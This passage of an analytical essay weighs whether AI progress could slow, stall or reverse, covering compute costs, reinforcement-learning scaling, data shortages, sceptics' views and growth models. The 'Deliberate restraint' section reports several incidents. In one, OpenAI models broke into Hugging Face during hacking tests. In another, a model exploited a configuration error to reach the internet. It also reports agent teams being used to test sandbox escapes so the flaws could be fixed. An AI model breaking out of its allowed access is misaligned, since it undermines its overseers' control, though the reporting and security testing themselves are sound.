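Progress could also slow much earlier because computing power becomes harder to buy. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better hardware provides only about 1.4-fold growth a year, according to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord's essays. Spending therefore has to rise almost threefold a year to sustain the overall growth. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor would cost about $190 billion in five years and over $1.5 trillion in seven.

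For comparison, the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans. Landymore quotes him in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* and cites a Morgan Stanley projection that spending on AI data centres will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. Companies may well sustain such growth for a few more years, but not many. Larger projects also take longer to build, and Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that these lead times would slow the growth of computing.

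None of this would stop progress overnight. Suppose chipmakers stop expanding and produce the same number of chips every year. A developer that starts with 100 units of computing and adds 100 a year would have 200, then 300, then 400. Its annual growth would fall from 100% to 50% to 33%, but its total would keep rising until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. Meanwhile, its researchers could keep looking for better algorithms on their existing machines. A power shortage would have much the same effect, since it would limit how many new data centres could open but leave existing ones running.

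Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would matter. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They assume that developers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also need computing. From these assumptions, and from the steady growth of both computing and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, they derive a simple rule:

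growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing

Here c is a constant, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Their figures imply a c of about 0.9, which means that ten times as much computing makes the horizon nearly eight times as long. About half of this effect comes from larger training runs, and the rest comes from better algorithms found through extra experiments.

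To test part of the model, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the time horizon rose in about a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they corrected for inefficient training. The line showed signs of flattening at the top, and they acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

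The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth in computing starts to slow around 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2029, but in this forecast they reach it in 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the work remains when the slowdown starts. If progress halved in speed at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would arrive a year late, and one due five years later would arrive five years late. If returns to computing also flatten, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

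METR's own paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also expects limits on computing to slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would put more effort into algorithms. It also considers substantial automation of AI research likely once systems can handle tasks that take people tens of hours, which would bring a one-month horizon sooner. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this speedup by assuming that experiments, rather than researchers, are the bottleneck. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, and the number of automated researchers could grow much faster.

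The trend behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast has also changed. They started from horizons that doubled every seven months, but METR's later data showed them doubling about twice as fast from 2024 onwards. If the faster pace lasts, the forecast dates are too late. Companies had apparently not increased their computing any faster than before, which suggests that something other than the total amount of computing produced much of the recent progress. Ord has an explanation of what that was and why it may soon run out.

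### Why Ord expects slowing from 2027

In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that developers had been getting most of the benefit of reinforcement learning with very little additional computing. His evidence came mainly from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. They show how scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose as OpenAI used more computing for either reinforcement learning or inference (running the finished model). Using 100 times as much computing for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

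This inefficiency hardly mattered at first, because developers had spent so little on reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, and another raises it to 200. The next tenfold increase takes it to 1,100, 5.5 times as much. Ord believed that the leading companies were close to this point, and a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached it.

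From there, further gains require far more computing. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 chips. To get a million times as much computing, it would have to replace each of those chips with five data centres of the same size and use as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

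That leaves inference as the main way to get better results from more computing. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord also thinks longer inference gives a system more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought that developers could still increase reinforcement learning perhaps 100-fold, and that new data centres would add computing in the meantime. METR's time horizons might keep rising for longer, because they barely reflect how much a system costs to run. He said scaling might be about half as important as it had been, unless someone found something new to scale, but he did not claim that progress would fall to half its speed.

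Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes two parts of this argument, starting with how long inference stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI thinks the price of a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The trend may exaggerate the improvement, though, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

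Epoch AI also objects to the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Reinforcement learning has probably also become more efficient since then. In one comparison of training methods on much smaller models, the better method's slope was more than twice the other's. If developers achieved the same improvement with their largest models, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would do what Ord thought would take 10,000 times as much.

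The estimate of 10,000 is therefore weak, but Ord's point about costs doesn't depend on it. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost of training, increasing it tenfold again raises the total cost nearly tenfold. Anyone who expects the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 to continue has to explain what will replace reinforcement learning as a cheap source of improvement.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that ordinary progress in algorithms and hardware will be enough, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. While spending is still growing, training compute grows fourfold a year, including the hardware gains, and with the same algorithmic gains a tenfold increase in effective compute takes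 about eleven months. On these figures, progress would slow rather than stall when spending levelled off, falling to somewhat more than half its former rate.

This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate without a growing supply of computing for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume they would not. If they are right, algorithmic progress slows as well and the decline is steeper. If AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing them better, the decline is gentler and may not happen at all. Ord's second phase might start late or stay weak if spending levels off before AI systems can do most of the research, but if spending levels off afterwards, the acceleration may already have produced large advances in AI.

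### Could AI get worse?

In all these scenarios, each year's systems are still better than the last. Reversing capability itself is much harder, because a trained model is a computer file that the developer can go back to if its successor turns out worse. Capability falls only if people lose the files, the computers that run them, or permission to use them.

One proposed route is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. It can happen when developers train each model on the previous model's text. Suppose one word in every 1,000 of human writing is "heron", and the first model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word, in which case the model will never write it. The next model learns only from that model's text, so it can't recover the word. Rare facts can disappear in the same way, and the text gets less varied with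 each generation.

Mixing in real data prevents this. If 100 of the 1,000 words come from human writing each time, a lost word has about a 10% chance of returning in every generation, so it never disappears for good. Developers have the human text they used before, and they can check machine-written proofs and programs before training on them. To suffer a full collapse, they would have to throw away good data and ignore falling test scores, and even then they would still have the earlier models.

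In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found a subtler problem they call "self-improvement reversal". They repeatedly trained three small open models on their own answers. Each model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and the researchers checked them against the known solution. One method trained the model on its correct answers, another trained it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, and a third alternated between the two.

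Scores improved at first. Llama 2 rose from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After four or five rounds, the gains usually levelled off or slipped slightly. Wu and colleagues found that the first-round version of one model, Mistral-7B, could already solve nearly all of the problems that later versions solved at the first attempt, if it was given up to 64 attempts. The training had mostly taught the model to choose the right answer from among those it could already produce.

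Other abilities got worse while one improved, which a single score can hide. The model's answers became less varied with every round. When it was trained on GSM8K, two of the three methods lowered its scores on algebra problems from a different test. The third raised its overall score on those problems but widened the gap between its scores on the easiest and hardest ones.

These models were tiny by present standards, with 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers, and each was trained on one narrow set of problems. Larger systems trained with reinforcement learning have since solved mathematics problems that no earlier AI had solved, so this kind of training can evidently do more than select among answers a model already had. Developers who train heavily for a few tests still risk losing a model's other abilities. Users may notice the loss when a new version replaces one they preferred. Landymore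 reports that many users found GPT-5 worse to talk to than its predecessor, even though its benchmark scores were slightly higher. But a company can bring back the old version, so a worse release doesn't reduce what it is able to offer.

### A financial crash

A financial crash would affect the money and computing that research depends on. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, told The Guardian that AI might hit an unforeseen wall, which could cause a real financial crash. He said investors were putting in trillions on the expectation that progress would continue at about its current pace. In the same interview, which Landymore quotes, he called a stall "a minority scenario" and said continued progress was more likely.

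The investments are large enough to make the danger plausible. David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote that only artificial general intelligence could justify the sums proposed for the coming decade. Some of the companies also depend on one another. The chipmaker Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Evans is less worried, because he thinks AI can transform advertising, search and software without becoming generally intelligent.

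In Bengio's scenario, the crash follows a technical disappointment and makes it worse. Slower progress drives investors away, companies buy less computing power, and progress slows further. This is the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, but in reverse. It could turn a modest slowdown into a long one, even if the original technical problem was not very serious.

Still, trained models and data centres do not vanish when a company goes bankrupt, and someone would probably buy them cheaply. A crash would therefore slow the growth of capability much more than it would lower its level. The main exception is systems that need a great deal of computing to perform well. Based on Ord's AIME figures, a model that scores 80% might score only 20% with a hundredth of the inference. If providers could no longer afford to run their models for long, users would get worse results from the same models.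 A war that destroyed chip factories could have a similar but longer-lasting effect, because the remaining chips would wear out and nobody could replace them.

### Deliberate restraint

In 2026 developers also slowed down by choice. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused training of its most powerful models for two weeks, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued to train and test on a smaller scale. It also expanded its monitoring of what its strongest models do, which adds about 20% to the computing those models use.

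OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also resumed internal inference that day, so during the pause even its own staff apparently had to do at least some of their work without its best models. This is the closest thing to a reversal in this record, though it was very short and limited to one company.

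Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about 7% of a year. They delayed some work but did not change how fast it could go afterwards. The extra monitoring is also more like a delay than a lasting slowdown. If it applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and computing grew fourfold a year, the company would make up the 20% in about seven weeks. To lower the growth rate permanently, pauses would have to recur or the burden of safety measures would have to keep growing.

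Withholding a finished model can hide progress without stopping it. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It published the full model about nine months later, in November. If a company uses a withheld model for its own research, progress can continue while its products stay the same, and outsiders may mistake this for a technical stall.

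Ord mentions stronger forms of restraint, including limits on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement. If a government capped the yearly gain at a fixed amount, progress would become linear, which would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A cap in one country would also let developers elsewhere catch up. To lower capability, governments would have to take existing systems out of use, and anyone who had kept a copy of a system's files and enough chips to run it could undo the reversal.

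## The case that a barrier stops progress in some fields

A shortage of chips or money would slow AI progress in every field at once, but other barriers can stop progress in only some fields. For that to happen in a given field, developers must be unable to improve the system directly in that field, and what the system learns in other fields must not transfer.

AI systems' abilities are already very uneven. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that a language model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to doing a lawyer's job, and could still lose at noughts and crosses. He infers that systems get good at whatever they have a chance to practise. If he is right, a barrier exists wherever a system can't practise, or can't learn enough from the practice it gets.

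### No reliable score

Reinforcement learning works best where a proof checker or a set of tests can score every attempt. Nobody has an equivalent for writing a good biography or running a ministry, so developers have to use a substitute, such as another model's rating of the result. Training then improves whatever the substitute rewards. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

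This can happen even in programming. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Suppose 100 fixes pass the graders and 50 of them are good enough to use. A training method that raised the number of passing fixes to 120 would look like a 20% improvement, even if only 50 were still usable.

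Self-improvement depends on the same kind of judgement. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line because too often it did not work. If a system can't tell whether what it has just built is any good, self-improvement may stop after the first round.

The lack of an automatic score is mostly a problem for today's methods. People learn to write biographies from occasional and noisy feedback, so a better learner could presumably do the same. People can also recognise better work than they can produce, so human judges can help a system improve somewhat beyond human level. But no system could improve without any feedback, because it would have no way to tell better work from worse.

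### When public text runs out

Pretraining needs text rather than scores. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when language models would use up the text people published online. Its first version forecast a limit in 2026, according to Fortune (2024), and its 2024 revision gave a median date of 2028.

To estimate the supply, they started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Two adjustments then largely cancel out. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can make that part worth up to five times its size. This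 leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and demand was growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 330 to 500 trillion tokens in four years, so demand would catch up with supply around 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

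Other sources of text would not help for long. Private messages and closed social media might delay the limit by a year and a half, but using them would greatly harm privacy. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Later estimates broadly agree with this projection. Depue's *A Stargate for Data* puts the useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the difference between 300 and 400 trillion changes the projected date by only four months. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that by 2026, leading models were training on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens.

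*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that a shortage of text has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. But it also notes that the overall pace of progress held up in 2025 because developers had found new techniques such as reinforcement learning. Villalobos and colleagues had thought that public text could not sustain scaling beyond the decade, but that developers would probably find a way round the problem. They considered synthetic data, which models generate themselves, one of the most promising options. They were more confident about it in mathematics, programming and games, where results are easy to verify.

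Running out of public text therefore limits today's methods, but it has not stopped progress so far. It cannot limit intelligence in general, since people become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the web. However, Depue warns that developers are also running out of hard problems for reinforcement learning, the technique that kept progress going when text ran short.

### Work that nobody wrote down

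In many fields, even an unlimited supply of web text would leave out what a system needs to learn. Reed distinguishes text about a task from a record of someone doing it. Code is a special case because the text is the work. For most other jobs, the web has descriptions, commentary and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He gives the example of Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online, which Claude can write about persuasively but isn't great at playing. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he adds, meaning that start-ups don't publish a step-by-step record of how they raised money.

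Training data lacks tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never put into words. Records of long projects are also scarce. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that developers lack suitable data for training a system to reason reliably over months-long work, and that this could delay the automation of AI research.

Developers currently fill such gaps one at a time. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single weakness observed in a leading model. Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and marking schemes. Some fields do not have that many. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, says the supply of top specialists in attacking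 AI systems is limited. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed therefore concludes that automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. A system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests but not much better at anything outside. An algorithm that needs a tenth as many examples is no help if there are no examples. He thinks the data will arrive only as companies use AI throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive. He expects this to delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

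AI companies might overcome the shortage by buying more data. Depue estimates that they already spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers, and he expects this to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. He believes that with the necessary data and some further progress in algorithms and computing, existing methods could automate most economically valuable work.

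No system, however intelligent, can learn facts that it cannot observe or infer. Missing data therefore limits any system, but only until someone collects it. The amount needed depends on the system. One that learned like a good apprentice might need to watch a single worker for a few months.

### Experiments that take time

Some data does not exist because nobody has run the experiment. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that there are far too many combinations of conditions and atomic structures to test each one physically, so it recommends synthetic data. Simulation works well where scientists know the equations, but a commenter on Depue's essay points out that it works less well for living cells, because nobody can accurately simulate a process they don't yet understand.

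Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), discuss a similar problem with putting AI to work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that a system for booking travel has to learn from its failures in real use. This takes time, and customers may not want to use a system that is still making mistakes. He thinks AI systems that write research reports have worked better than ones that shop because a bad paragraph is easy to delete, while a wrong purchase costs money.

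More intelligence would help a system choose which experiments to run. If finding a drug takes ten trials in sequence and each lasts a year, a system that chose its trials better might need only three, but those would still take three years. Running hundreds of trials at once might shorten the search further, but no amount of intelligence makes a one-year trial finish in a week. In such fields, the physical time experiments take sets a minimum generation time for any possible system.

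### Learning from few examples and on the job

Today's systems also seem to lack some abilities people have. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. A model that trains on 100 trillion tokens uses 500,000 times as much. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting everything the teenager learned about the physical world in 16 years.

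Patel argues that evolution didn't do our pretraining for us, because the human genome is too small to store as much learned detail as a leading model. The genome holds only about three gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the model's files take up terabytes. The genome could still specify a very good way of learning.

Bigger models learn more from each example, so perhaps scaling would close the gap. A formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study suggests that it would not. The study modelled a system's prediction error, L, as

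L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the second term is 0.82 times as large as the third when a developer divides a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and data. An infinitely large model would make the second term vanish, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its old size without increasing the total error. Because the third term changes so slowly with D, the developer could then use about 8.5 times less data, which is a tiny reduction compared with a factor of 500,000.

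The formula describes one way of training one kind of model, and Patel takes it as a sign that people learn on a different curve. Existing models can also learn more efficiently, by picking up a pattern from a few examples in their prompt without changing their parameters. Forethought thinks this ability could improve enormously and might eventually let a system learn a job by doing it. A model that cannot retain what it learns this way starts each new task with what it knew when training ended.

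Human brains show that efficient learning is physically possible, so this barrier applies only to today's methods. But developers may not find a more efficient method soon. Patel doubts that they have made much progress toward one in recent years, because better data may account for most of the improvement in AI.

### What no system could work out

A few limits would apply even to an ideal reasoner. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

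t = d × log₂(M/m) days

where m is the initial error and M is the largest error anyone can tolerate. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Making the measurements 1,000 times more precise then extends the forecast by about 20 days. Another 20 days requires another 1,000-fold improvement. A superintelligence might design better instruments, but it could not reason its way around missing measurements.

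Reed argues that markets set a similar limit. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that prices combine knowledge scattered among millions of people, who reveal much of it only when they buy and sell. An AI in a data centre can't simulate that information accurately because the information doesn't exist until people trade. Once the AI can sell things, though, it gets the same information as everyone else, so the limit applies only while it stays isolated.

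Narayanan doubts that some supposed abilities are possible even in theory. For example, running a successful company means having an edge over competitors, and an AI that everyone can use gives nobody an edge. This is a good reason not to treat "running a company" as a fixed level of skill. But an AI that is no better than rival AIs can still be far better than any human, and Cotra replies that people might still have to hand over all the important decisions to AI to compete.

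These limits hold for any possible system, but they hold for people too, so they say little about whether AI will reach superintelligence.

### Marcus, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor

The best-known sceptics agree that making today's models bigger won't be enough, but they disagree about what is missing.

Marcus believes that language models alone cannot deliver general intelligence. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) observed that companies demonstrated their reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where the companies could generate huge amounts of verified data. He thought the approach was unlikely to work as well in the "open-ended real world". He wants developers to add models of cause and effect, along with the symbol manipulation he proposed in 2022, and to learn from how people reason.

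He also argues, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), that companies have quietly started taking this advice and now use symbolic methods, for instance in Claude's programming tool, while still claiming in public that scale is enough. If so, his claim about pure language models has become harder to test, because the leading systems are no longer pure language models. Progress in these systems would not refute him, but it would also do little to support a prediction that AI is about to stall.

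Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Marcus's 2022 essay, but he too thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what children and animals learn about the physical world by watching it and acting on it. He wants neural networks to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data, so they can predict the consequences of different actions and plan accordingly.

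In comparing people and models, Patel responds to arguments of this kind by noting that people who are blind or deaf receive much less sensory data and are just as intelligent. This is strong evidence against the idea that people owe their intelligence to the volume of what they see and hear. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's emphasis on action, since blind people still learn by touching and moving things.

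In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society but reject the view that it is like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan expects this to take decades, and O'Reilly quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception.

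Kapoor and Narayanan have adjusted their view of what AI systems can do. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors criticised Google for not releasing the code or the run's records, without which nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing software. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

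Only Marcus and LeCun predict a barrier in the strict sense, and each thinks a different method would get past it. Marcus would combine neural networks with symbols, while LeCun would change what the networks learn from and what they try to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the method, because even a much better system would go through the same slow process of adoption. It is therefore mainly an argument that AI will change the world slowly, and does not by itself show that capability will stop rising.

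### How one slow field holds back the rest

A barrier in one field can slow work that mostly takes place in others. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster but cannot speed up the other 10. The project now takes 0.9 days plus 10 days, or 10.9 in total, so it is about 9 times faster instead of 100.

In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

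1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if the 90% took no time, the project would be only 10 times faster. Further improvement in the fields where AI is already strong would barely speed up the project, whereas halving the time spent on the other 10% would raise the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 17.

The same arithmetic applies to AI research. If a tenth of the work is judging which experiments are worth running, and AI cannot do that part, research as a whole can go at most 10 times as fast while people still do that part at the old pace.

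When one part of a project becomes much faster, people also look for ways to use more of it and less of the slow part. A drug company might run thousands of simulations to avoid most of its laboratory tests. If that cut the slow part from 10 days to 2, the project would take 2.9 days, a 34-fold speed-up. The tenfold limit therefore holds only if the slow part can be neither avoided nor shortened. A legally required clinical trial comes close to this.

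### Could automated research remove the barriers?

Forethought gives the most detailed reply to Reed. In its scenario, AI first becomes superhuman at AI research, where developers can watch the work directly and build training tasks for whatever the AI does badly. The automated researchers then look for an algorithm that learns a new job from no more examples than a person needs. If they find one, nobody has to collect millions of examples of every task. For each occupation, a thousand people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide over 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI in competitive industries to learn most work within a year of this burst of research.

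Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which algorithm was best without testing the candidates on a wide range of real problems. Forethought answers that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. The human brain evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet it can learn string theory. Developers could invent an algorithm using mathematics and programming, try it on unfamiliar software and a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it worked on those too.

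This is a good answer to the claim that an isolated system could make no progress outside its own tests. But the examples are all famous successes. They show that some learning algorithms work far beyond the field they came from, but they don't show how often an algorithm that looks general turns out not to be general.

The reply also holds only if the burst of research can begin. Forethought concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good judgement about what to investigate. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms. If he is right, the system would lack the skill it needs to invent a better way of learning.

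A second assumption is that a lack of computing power won't stop the acceleration. Forethought accepts that it could if the supply of chips is nearly fixed, because some new algorithms work well only in larger training runs. Forethought also assumes businesses will hand over records of their work, although AI companies currently promise never to train on customers' data in order to win business. It thinks offering high prices or exclusive deals would persuade enough businesses, and that competition would put pressure on the rest.

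Even in Forethought's scenario, data causes some delay. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it can no longer improve by imitating them and has to create better examples for itself. It also has to learn new techniques without millions of human-written explanations. Forethought expects such problems to lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time, but that figure is a judgement. AlphaZero surpassed human players by training on its own games, but success at a board game is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce better-than-human examples of AI research.

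If everything went as Forethought hopes, AI could overcome the barriers from inefficient learning and missing records, but physical experiments would still take time. A system that had learned from 300 years of recorded medical practice would have roughly the same knowledge as good doctors, but testing whether its new drug was safe would still require waiting for a trial.

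## Whether AI's help outpaces the growing difficulty of research

Even if nothing blocks progress outright, each improvement to AI may be harder to find than the last. AI systems that help with the research have the opposite effect. Economists who study the self-improvement loop ask which effect is stronger, and most start from the same equation.

### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general. In the form that Ord gives for AI, it is

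dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing), L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

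Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of computing, C. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = kA^r, where k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β

If λ is greater than β, then r is above 1 and the growth rate itself keeps rising. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Take λ = 0.75 and start from A = 1. With β = 0.5, r is 1.25 and the solution is A = (1 − kt/4)⁻⁴. With β = 1, r is 0.75 and the solution is A = (1 + kt/4)⁴. If k is 1 per year, kt is simply the number of years:

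| kt | β = 0.5 (r = 1.25) | β = 0.75 (r = 1) | β = 1 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 55 | 16 |

With β = 0.5, every doubling of efficiency, A, raises its growth rate by 19%, and A becomes infinite at kt = 4. With β = 1, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 16%, and A has grown only 16-fold by then. The equation stops applying before A becomes infinite, because it leaves out ceilings on efficiency and minimum generation times.

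Growth continues when β = 1, though, and efficiency still reaches 256, at kt = 12 instead of 3. This growth would look like a slowdown on a logarithmic scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation can't produce a barrier, so showing that the loop is too weak to explode doesn't show that AI will stall short of superintelligence.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

The equation also suggests how to estimate λ and β from history. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then the growing research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. This happens when

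growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort = λ/β

We call this the returns ratio. If it is above 1, progress by AI researchers would keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. The ratio is 1.5 in the explosive case above and 0.75 in the slow one.

Moore's law shows why this ratio matters more than the difficulty of research alone. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades. But according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, Nick Bloom and three other economists found that keeping this up now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. The finding does show that β is above zero, and sceptics often cite it as evidence that ideas run out. But over the roughly four decades of their data, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. The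 returns ratio was therefore about 5, far above the level a loop would have needed to sustain itself if chips could have done their own research.

The same caution applies to the findings of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has required more research spending, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. However, β was above zero in all three columns of the table, including the one that ended in an explosion. The rising cost of each gain would prevent an explosion only if it rose faster than AI could expand the supply of research.

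In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", David Thorstad gives four reasons, besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, to doubt that self-improving systems could grow quickly for long. A prediction of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary, so it needs unusually good evidence. A single slow part of the process can hold up everything else. Energy and materials are finite. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in performance, as in chess. He thinks that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives enough evidence to overcome these doubts. In Bostrom's account, a system's rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Thorstad sees little reason to assume that recalcitrance would stay low.

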